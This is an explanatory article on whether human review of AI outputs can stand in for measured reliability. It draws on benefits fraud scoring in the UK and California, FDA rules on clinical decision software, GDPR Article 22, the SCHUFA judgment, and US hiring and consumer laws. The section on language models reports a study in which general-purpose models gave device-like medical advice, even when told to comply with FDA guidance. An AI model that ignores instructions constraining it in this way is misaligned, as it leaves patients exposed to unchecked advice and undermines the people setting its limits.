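# Whether human oversight can substitute for demonstrated AI reliability

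## What does it mean for human review to stand in for proof of reliability?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system produces and has the power to change it. Many laws and policies allow an organisation to use an AI system to inform serious decisions as long as a person reviews the output. Often these rules set no limit on the system's error rate and do not require anyone to measure it. Regulators, courts and ethicists disagree about whether human review makes up for that gap.

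In a simple case, a benefits office has more claims than its staff can examine, so it buys a program that scores each claim for fraud risk. A caseworker reviews the file for each high-scoring claim and decides whether to pay. The company that sells the program has never said how often a high score goes to an honest claimant, and the office has never counted. When claimants' groups object, the office answers that caseworkers, not the program, make every decision.

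The office is fictional, but both halves of the story have real counterparts. Fraud scores are sold commercially. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about one such product, Fraud Detect, in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). By EPIC's count, Thomson Reuters offered it to agencies in at least 42 states. One version raised an alert when a benefits recipient travelled 25 miles or more to a big store or asked for a card balance twelve times in a year, and turned such alerts into a score from 0 to 100.

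A real agency has also given the answer about caseworkers. Since 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes a spokesperson's reply to criticism of the model: "Real people always make the final call". According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP gave the same assurance in November 2026 about another model, which it is testing to choose claims for review. Unlike the fictional office, DWP built the advances model itself and has published some figures about it.

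In the fictional case, the software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The caseworker who approves or overrides individual results is the *reviewer*. DWP is both provider and deployer, but when two organisations hold the roles, each can say the other is responsible. EPIC notes that Thomson Reuters marketed Fraud Detect to benefits agencies on the same web page where it told customers not to use the product to establish anyone's eligibility for government benefits.

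### What the office has not shown

The office lacks *demonstrated reliability*, meaning a measured error rate for a stated task and population, with enough cases to support it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a similar standard in its risk framework, which EPIC cites, that a system be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" before anyone deploys it.

A performance figure can fall well short of proving reliability. DWP reports that its model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random control sample. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, explains that this figure, 2.9, is the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers judged fraudulent divided by the share they judged fraudulent in the sample. A model with that ratio could be wrong about most of the requests it flags or very few of them. If caseworkers refuse 1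 request in 100 in the sample, they refuse about 3 in 100 of the flagged ones, and DWP goes on to pay the other 97. If they refuse 30 in 100 in the sample, they refuse about 90 in 100 of the flagged ones. DWP told MPs that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, but it withholds how often it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the flagged requests that was.

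DWP's measure of accuracy is also a problem, because it counts a flag as correct if the caseworker then refuses payment. A caseworker who wrongly turns away an honest claimant therefore improves the model's score.

The definition mentions a population because an average can hide how poorly a model performs for one group. Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and undertook to retrain it. In July 2026 it wrote to MPs again, this time about a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

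*Human oversight*, or human review, is a person's judgment on a particular output, before or after it takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the example of a judge who decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. *Institutional oversight* is a decision by an organisation or the public about whether anyone may use the system at all.

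Human oversight and institutional oversight can differ widely, as a case in California shows. In December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, to score nearly 10 million unemployment claims, and then stopped payment on the 1.1 million that looked suspicious. At least 600,000 of those were legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*, which the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal advisers published in February 2022, mentions no caseworker who examined the claims before payment stopped. Under human oversight, a caseworker would have done so. The analysts proposed institutional oversight by advising the legislature to reject the contracts for the scoring tools.

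Some writers use "human oversight" for both checking single outputs and evaluating the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat a radiologist who corrects one report, a designer who watches a system's performance drift and a compliance officer who orders retraining as layers of a single activity. This broad usage is reasonable because all three reduce harm, but it obscures the substitution at issue in the benefits office, where checking single outputs is used to excuse not evaluating the system.

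Outsiders have examined DWP's model at the system level, but only to a limited extent. After a site visit, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Much of what DWP showed the watchdog was classified, so the public can see little of the data behind this conclusion.

The party with the *burden of proof* on a question must produce evidence, and loses if that evidence falls short. Nobody in the fictional office knows how often the score is wrong, so the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden. If the office bears it, the office has to measure how often the score is wrong or stop using it. If the claimants bear it, their objection fails because they lack a figure that only the office or its supplier could produce. When the office responds that a caseworker decides,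 it shifts the burden to the claimants without anybody having argued that it belongs there.

Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) records a parliamentary question about whether DWP collects data on errors and false positives from its fraud-detection tools. The minister, Andrew Western, replied that DWP processes data with "meaningful human input", pointed to the fairness assessment and repeated the threefold comparison, but gave no count of errors. In October 2026 another member asked what proportion of AI referrals for investigation DWP had upheld. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) reports the department's answer, which gave no rates and said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. In California, the burden of proof fell on claimants themselves. Workers whose payments had stopped had to prove their identity through an online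 face-matching service or lose their accounts permanently.

### Three arrangements

Rules can combine review and evidence in three ways. They differ in what would oblige the office to stop using its score.

Under *review instead of evidence*, the office may carry on as long as a person decides. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an example. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Green cites it among policies that permit an algorithm because a human has a role. The restriction no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision, and the article sets no limit on the error rate of the system that advises the person.

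Under *review as well as evidence*, the office would have to stop if either were missing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce what Gaube and colleagues call residual risks, which technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The reviewer deals with the risks that remain after the provider's own safety work, which the provider must still do.

Under *evidence instead of review*, the case for the system rests on its measured performance, and nobody checks individual outputs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes industrial failures that unfold within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. An operator has no time to work out what is happening, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and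 the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

In practice, an organisation can combine these. DWP monitors its model and publishes comparisons, which provides some evidence. But when it explains why continued use is reasonable, it lists among its safeguards, "crucially", that a human always reviews the evidence and decides. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, likewise calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard". It is hard to tell from either document how poorly the model would have to perform before review by a caseworker was no longer enough.

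### Why checking a machine is difficult

A caseworker who reads the file may still not be an independent check because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, despite contrary evidence. Suppose a wage slip shows the wrong month. A caseworker who would otherwise see a clerical mistake might take the slip for a forgery after seeing a high fraud score. The caseworker might also approve a claim with real signs of fraud because the system didn't flag it.

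In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls it a mistake to assume that a decision is not automated merely because a human supervises it. This applies to the benefits office's reply. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Operators may also suspect an error but let it stand, perhaps because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to dispute a system that handles specialised data.

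To limit automation bias, DWP does not show caseworkers the risk rating or tell them that the model generated the referral, and it mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones. This removes the most direct source of bias, although a caseworker may still guess that something prompted the referral. These measures do less to catch errors in requests that the model does not flag. The department states that a human makes every payment decision, but the same DWP record refers to advance requests that are "approved automatically". Caseworkers see only a random sample of the requests that the model rates as low risk, which lets DWP monitor missed fraud.

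Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, found a problem that would remain even if the reviewer were alert and unprejudiced. She wrote about control rooms in process industries, where computers had taken over operators' manual work. The operators stayed to watch the computers and step in when something went wrong.

Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators who no longer run the process also lose practice at it, yet they have to take over when it is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that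 the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

The irony Bainbridge called more serious is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Where the rules of a decision can be fully specified, the computer applies them faster, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

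How much of this applies to a benefits office is debatable. A caseworker has hours where a plant operator may have seconds, and can phone the claimant or ask for a document that the program never had. With that extra information, a person can correct a machine that is better on average. The problem is worst when the reviewer sees only what the machine saw. Bainbridge also assumed that the machine was better than the operator, while the office in the fictional case does not know whether its score is better than a caseworker's judgment. Bainbridge wanted to keep the operator. She recommended better displays, simulator practice and time on manual control, and remarked that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people.

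### Two claims in one answer

"A caseworker makes every decision" can support two claims. One is that review lowers the error rate, so that fewer honest claimants lose their money than if the office simply followed the score. The other is that review makes it unnecessary to know the error rate. People easily move from the first claim to the second because a helpful safeguard seems like a reason to stop worrying.

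Review lowers the error rate only if caseworkers correct more wrong results than they introduce. Whether they do is a factual question whose answer depends on the task, the reviewer and the time allowed, and researchers have measured how often people catch AI errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the caseworkers in the fictional office clear four of every five honest claimants whom the score flags, and make no other mistakes. Review then helps a great deal. If 50 of every 1,000 flags fall on honest people, 10 of them still lose their benefits, and if 600 do, 120 lose them. The caseworkers are equally good in both cases, and nobody can tell which case the office is in without measuring.

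The claim that the error rate no longer matters needs a stronger premise. It looks plausible if the benefits caseworker never sees the score, gathers the evidence afresh and would reach the same decision had the file arrived by chance. The score then determines only whose file gets a closer look. Honest claimants who are wrongly flagged face some scrutiny and delay, and DWP puts the median delay at one day for the flagged requests that its caseworkers approve. Groups that the model flags too often still face more of both, and fraud that the model misses mostly goes unexamined.

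Even then, someone has to measure how often the caseworker is right, because the outcome depends on it and high accuracy can't be assumed. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a task force that California's governor set up in 2020 found that state employees uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they had picked out for more thorough review. The employees were following the department's ordinary manual procedure, months before it bought the fraud score.

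## Why can some medical software skip premarket review if a doctor can check it?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to check the evidence that a new medical device is safe and performs well before it can be sold. This is called *premarket review*. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some medical software from this review if a health professional can check the reasons behind its advice, so the professional's check takes the place of evidence given to the FDA.

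The exemption covers part of *clinical decision support*, software that uses information about a patient to suggest a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. A simple program might warn a doctor that a patient with asthma should not take a certain kind of beta blocker. A more complex program might use past patients' outcomes to predict whether intensive care would help a new patient.

*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) traces the exemption to a dispute over how far the FDA's authority reached. In 2013 the FDA and its counterparts abroad defined a category of stand-alone software that counts as a medical device in its own right. Software companies feared broad regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law. Congress responded with section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software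 from the legal definition of a device. Four mostly handle administration, wellness, health records and data transfer. The fifth is decision support, the only kind whose exemption depends on whether a professional can check the software's advice.

### The four criteria

The U.S. Code excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device only if the software meets four criteria, which concern what the developer intends it to do. The examples here come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the law.

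1. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.
2. It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device.
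4. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

### How the doctor takes over from the regulator

Under the fourth criterion, the doctor judges the software instead of the FDA. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It matches the diagnosis and test results in the patient's record to published practice guidelines, names those guidelines, shows how the patient fits their criteria and points out missing data. A doctor with enough time and training can look up the guidelines and check whether the program applied them correctly.

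That satisfies the fourth criterion, and if the program meets the other three, it is not a device. The FDA can demand evidence before sale only for devices, so the developer can sell the program without showing the agency how often its lists are wrong. Doctors then have to notice the errors one patient at a time. Relying on doctors this way is fairly easy to defend for this program, because the guidelines are public and a doctor can spot a mismatch.

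None of the four criteria limits the software's error rate. The FDA does advise developers to explain how they built and validated the algorithm by giving doctors a plain-language summary of the method, a description of the data, and the results of any clinical studies, so that doctors can judge how well the software would work for their own patients. This advice is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it still lets doctors review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA also sets no score that the studies must reach.

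The emphasis on disclosure is clearest in an example of a program that does not meet the criterion. A developer trains the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, and gives doctors a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because doctors cannot tell what information it takes from the record, how independent the validation cases were from the training cases, or which variables led to the recommendation. The developer could fix all of these problems by disclosing more, without making the program more accurate. Another developer could openly report mediocre results and meet the criterion. Doctors might then refuse to use the product, but only if they read and understand the validation summary.

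The exemption removes less protection than it might seem to, because premarket review does not always involve strong evidence. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, most AI-enabled devices have reached the market through a route called 510(k), which often requires no clinical trial. Instead, the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Still, someone other than the developer examines the case for the product before it goes on sale.

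### One recommendation, if there is no hurry

The FDA has changed its view of how much choice the software must leave to the doctor. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency's September 2022 guidance treated a program that gave a single answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. The guidance also brought several risk-scoring tools under FDA oversight, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke, according to Healthcare Dive. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance.

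In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency will exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce the legal requirements for devices. For example, a program may now recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

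The FDA did not change its interpretation of the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that gives a single recommendation apparently still counts as a device under the law, so its developer can skip premarket review only because of a policy that the FDA could reverse without new legislation.

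Covington also notes that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In one of the agency's examples, a program may present just one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The natural way to check whether they are improbable is to test how often the program is wrong to leave them out. The FDA does not ask for such a test before sale, and the doctor may see only the diagnosis the program kept.

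The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. The agency called this a minor correction, and it kept the main restriction on urgent uses. The FDA says software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore still a device. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators who have only seconds to respond.

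### The same risk score over two periods

The FDA illustrates the time limit with two programs that estimate a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a marker of strain on the heart. The programs differ only in how far ahead they predict.

One program predicts future medical events in general. If it reports a high risk for a smoker at a routine appointment, the doctor can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask about family history, consult the research and reassess the risk at the next visit. The FDA places this program under enforcement discretion.

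The other program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. If it reports a high risk for the same smoker, the doctor has to decide at once whether to send the patient to hospital, and careful checking could use up the time in which treatment would help. The FDA keeps oversight of this program.

The distinction doesn't depend on accuracy. The 24-hour program might be more accurate than the long-term score, yet only the 24-hour program needs premarket review. That makes sense if a doctor's review actually protects patients from errors in the long-term score.

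Extra time helps a doctor catch some kinds of error more than others. A doctor with enough time may find a mistyped reading or a condition missing from the record. But suppose the long-term program gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk and only 100 of them have an event. Its estimate is twice the true risk, and no doctor could discover this from one patient's blood pressure and smoking history. Somebody would have to follow the whole group for years. Errors in the 24-hour score would become apparent much sooner, because doctors know by the next day whether the event happened.

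The FDA also leaves the boundary between the two periods vague, with no cutoff in hours or days for when a prediction becomes urgent. It extends enforcement discretion to a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate counts as time-critical.

The long-term heart program would come back under FDA oversight if the developer added genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation, even though the doctor would have just as long to think.

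### Conclusions from data the doctor has not seen

In 2018, Evans and Ossorio, both law professors, raised an objection that goes beyond the problem of time. They distinguish software that applies established knowledge from software that infers new knowledge from data. A doctor can check a drug warning against the drug's label. But a program might instead mine the records of past intensive-care patients, find what the survivors had in common, and advise against admitting a new patient. That advice depends on many cases the doctor has never seen, and possibly on too many small influences for anyone to keep in mind at once.

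Even a full explanation might not help a doctor check an algorithm's output. In a hypothetical case from Evans and Ossorio, an algorithm finds that cancer patients who drive green cars tend to survive longer than those who drive red ones. The pattern might predict survival accurately, but a doctor couldn't confirm or reject it from medical knowledge. Evans and Ossorio wanted doctors to have access to the underlying data, and argued that US privacy law permits this for treatment. Doctors probably wouldn't have time to examine a large dataset between appointments, though. In 2026 the FDA asked developers of such software mainly to describe their data.

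Evans and Ossorio also object to the law's wording, which requires only that the developer *intend* the software's advice to be reviewable, whether or not it is. They explain that the FDA generally judges intent by what a manufacturer says about its product. A label that tells doctors to verify every recommendation could therefore be enough, even if the manufacturer knows that doctors do not understand the software or simply follow it.

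Evans and Ossorio thought the FDA could resist because it need not believe a developer's stated intention if that intention is impossible to carry out. To use this argument, the agency must be able to tell which software doctors can understand. They suggested that developers could show the output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made any sense.

They were writing about a 2017 draft of the guidance, which did not discuss machine learning. The 2026 version covers it, and the mammogram example gives the FDA clearer grounds for rejecting a developer's claim. The agency also says that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. But it does not require them to show that doctors reject bad recommendations, which would mean measuring how doctors perform and not just checking what information they can see.

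Evans and Ossorio did not want the FDA to review all medical software. They worried that long delays would keep doctors from using software that learns from real patients' data and might correct flaws in published research. They also warned that a doctor who overrides a well-validated program can make the decision worse.

### Gottlieb's case for a wider exemption

In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, gives more weight to the downsides of regulation. He argues that AI would be most useful inside electronic medical records, where it could combine test results, imaging and consultation reports. He feared that developers would leave such tools out because, under the 2022 guidance, the FDA might class them as devices merely for drawing on several sources, and might even class the whole record system as a device.

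Gottlieb thinks the FDA should look at how software presents its analysis rather than how clinicians might use it. In his view, a tool should not need premarket review if it adds to the information available to clinicians and makes no autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions.

Some evidence supports the claim that developers hold features back. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that some avoid explicit medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* cites a 2025 study in which developers avoided giving specific probabilities for the risks they predicted. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, but its example is also a problem for defenders of the exemption. The rule is meant to encourage review, but it can make review harder, because a doctor who sees "high risk" has less to evaluate than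 one who sees "30%".

The weak point in Gottlieb's argument is the assumption that a tool merely informs clinicians as long as they formally make the decision. He objects to regulating software tools just because clinicians are "likely to accept their analyses in full". If they do, their review catches few errors, and patients depend on the software's accuracy.

Under Gottlieb's proposal, developers would still have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would use data from actual care to verify that the tools improve decisions. He does not explain what authority the FDA would have to do this for software that is not legally a device. Enforcement discretion might solve this problem, because the FDA waives premarket review but keeps jurisdiction over the product.

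Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, disagreed with Gottlieb in an interview with Craven (2025, *Gottlieb*). Kesselheim wants the FDA to oversee all AI tools used in care because so little is known about how well AI interacts with medical decision-making. Gottlieb has since taken a middle position on models that academic medical centres develop for their own use. He thinks Congress should neither leave them unregulated nor have the FDA treat them as commercial devices (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

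### Language models outside the system

The Cures Act criteria suit software whose developer decides in advance what kind of advice it will give. A general-purpose language model can answer almost any medical question, whether or not its developer offers it for that purpose.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of advice that makes software a medical device. The FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support. Both models readily gave such advice across a range of scenarios. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that the models did so even when told to comply with FDA guidance. The models gave this advice most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises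 Questions About Safety*.

The study predates the 2026 guidance, so some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like then might now qualify for enforcement discretion. The emergency advice would not, because the FDA still assumes doctors have no time to check it. The finding describes the type of advice the models gave, not how often it was wrong.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects the 2026 guidance to bring generative AI into wider use for diagnosis, including within electronic records. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he warns that this could increase automation bias and leave new clinicians too dependent on software for routine tasks. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

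When patients use a chatbot themselves, no doctor reviews the advice. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. The exemption for doctors' software could not cover such a product, although under separate policies the FDA does not regulate some low-risk patient software.

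In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposed assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments on it. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency not to apply the new framework to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The discussion paper does not change the Cures Act exemption, which only Congress can rewrite.

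### What the exemption leaves in place

The government can still regulate exempt software. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must first find that its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", considering, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice. The Secretary must then publish the finding and its evidence with a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. Despite the exemption, the FDA can also regulate software that meets the criteria for class III, the class of devices that generally need the agency's approval before sale.

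This procedure reverses the burden of proof. Developers must produce evidence before selling a device that needs premarket review, but the government must produce evidence of danger before it can regulate exempt software. That evidence may be hard to get because, as Evans and Ossorio point out, exempt software falls outside the FDA's usual system for reporting harm, and contracts for electronic record systems often forbid users from discussing faults openly. They wanted the FDA to make developers of decision-support software give up such terms in return for the exemption.

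Malpractice law also still applies, though Evans and Ossorio expected liability to fall mainly on doctors who rely on software labeled as needing their verification.

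## Do other laws ask for less evidence when a person decides?

The Cures Act lets some medical software skip premarket review because a doctor can check its reasoning. Similarly, data protection and consumer laws often protect people from decisions that a machine makes alone, but much of that protection disappears once a person takes a real part in the decision. By contrast, most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a high-risk system whether or not anyone reviews its output.

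### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR allows an organisation to leave a significant decision about a person entirely to a machine only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

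Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application without any employee involved. The bank needs one of the three grounds, and the applicant can usually demand that a person review the decision. If a loan officer makes the decision with the software's advice, Article 22 no longer applies, so the bank needs no special ground and that article doesn't entitle the applicant to a review.

The switch also matters for evidence. Recital 71, which explains Article 22 in the GDPR's preamble, calls for suitable statistical procedures and for measures that correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error. Although a recital is not binding by itself and this one gives no figure, it is the closest the GDPR comes to a reliability standard for algorithms, and it belongs to the rules on automated decisions.

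Other duties still apply when a person decides. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing, which includes systematic profiling that informs significant decisions. The bank would have to describe the risks to applicants and what it will do about them, but it would not have to meet any particular error rate.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count. Lawyers call review that passes this test *meaningful human involvement*, meaning that the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to change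 the outcome.

The test is hard to apply to a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine. If a loan officer upholds 98 of the software's 100 rejections, the software may be very accurate, or the officer may be accepting its decisions without checking them. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the rejections without seeing the software's advice, which Article 22 doesn't require.

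The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggested a stricter assumption in September 2025. It wrote that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and oversee it accordingly. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating.

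The EDPS said it was not interpreting the law, so its presumption is advice about practice and does not change what Article 22 means. It also defined effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which is more demanding than the regulators' test. An organisation can use a job description to show that its reviewers have authority, but it can only show an effect on outcomes by comparing results with and without review.

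### A credit score as a decision

In the benefits office, one organisation supplies the score and another makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered the same arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

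The Court rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges wanted to close a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, those rules would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judgment therefore puts duties on the company that has the information. A supplier of fraud scores in the EU could be in SCHUFA's position if caseworkers refused nearly everyone with a high score.

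The judgment does only a limited amount to secure better evidence. The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as strong. A lender could make its reliance look weaker by telling staff to depart from the score more often, even if most of the departures were mistakes. The Court also did not ban such scores. SCHUFA needed one of the three grounds in Article 22, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German credit-scoring law provided one. It added that any such law must contain safeguards, including the statistical and error-reducing measures in recital 71.

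### The UK's lighter rules for full automation

Article 22 requires organisations to justify full automation. The UK has dropped most of that requirement through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires anyone judging this to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, Article 22C lets an organisation decide without a human reviewer at first if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government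 to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

This weakens the legal reason for DWP to insist that a person makes every final decision. If the department automated a significant decision that did not use sensitive data, data protection law would mainly require it to offer a review afterwards to people who complained. A claimant who did not realise that the machine was wrong would probably never ask for one. As under the EU rule, the safeguards do not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The law does not require a measured error rate in either case.

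### Hiring and consumer decisions in the United States

New York City requires a measurement, but only for some tools. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

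Under the city's rules, a score substantially assists a decision, and so falls under the law, if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. As with Article 22, the organisation has to show less when a person contributes more to the decision.

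The audit is also narrower than a test of reliability. It compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. This comparison may reveal discrimination, but a tool could select equal shares of men and women and still choose the wrong people. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Enforcement has also been weak. The responsible city department looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but in a December 2025 audit of the city's work,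 the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

California's privacy regulator applies its rules on *automated decision-making technology* only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, for example about jobs, loans or housing, must notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and in many cases let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

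California's definition of human involvement requires more than a sign-off. But a business that meets it is exempt from these rules, even if its software is often wrong and its reviewers rarely notice.

Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, required both evidence of performance and human review. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, so it could reach software that only advised a person. Developers had to give deployers documentation on how they had evaluated performance, and deployers had to complete impact assessments that included their performance measures. Human review was part of the appeal process. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, while they argued over how to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is mainly useful as an example of how such a law can be designed.

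### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law of that kind. It classes some systems as high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, and others because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III. The list covers uses in eight areas, including choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits.

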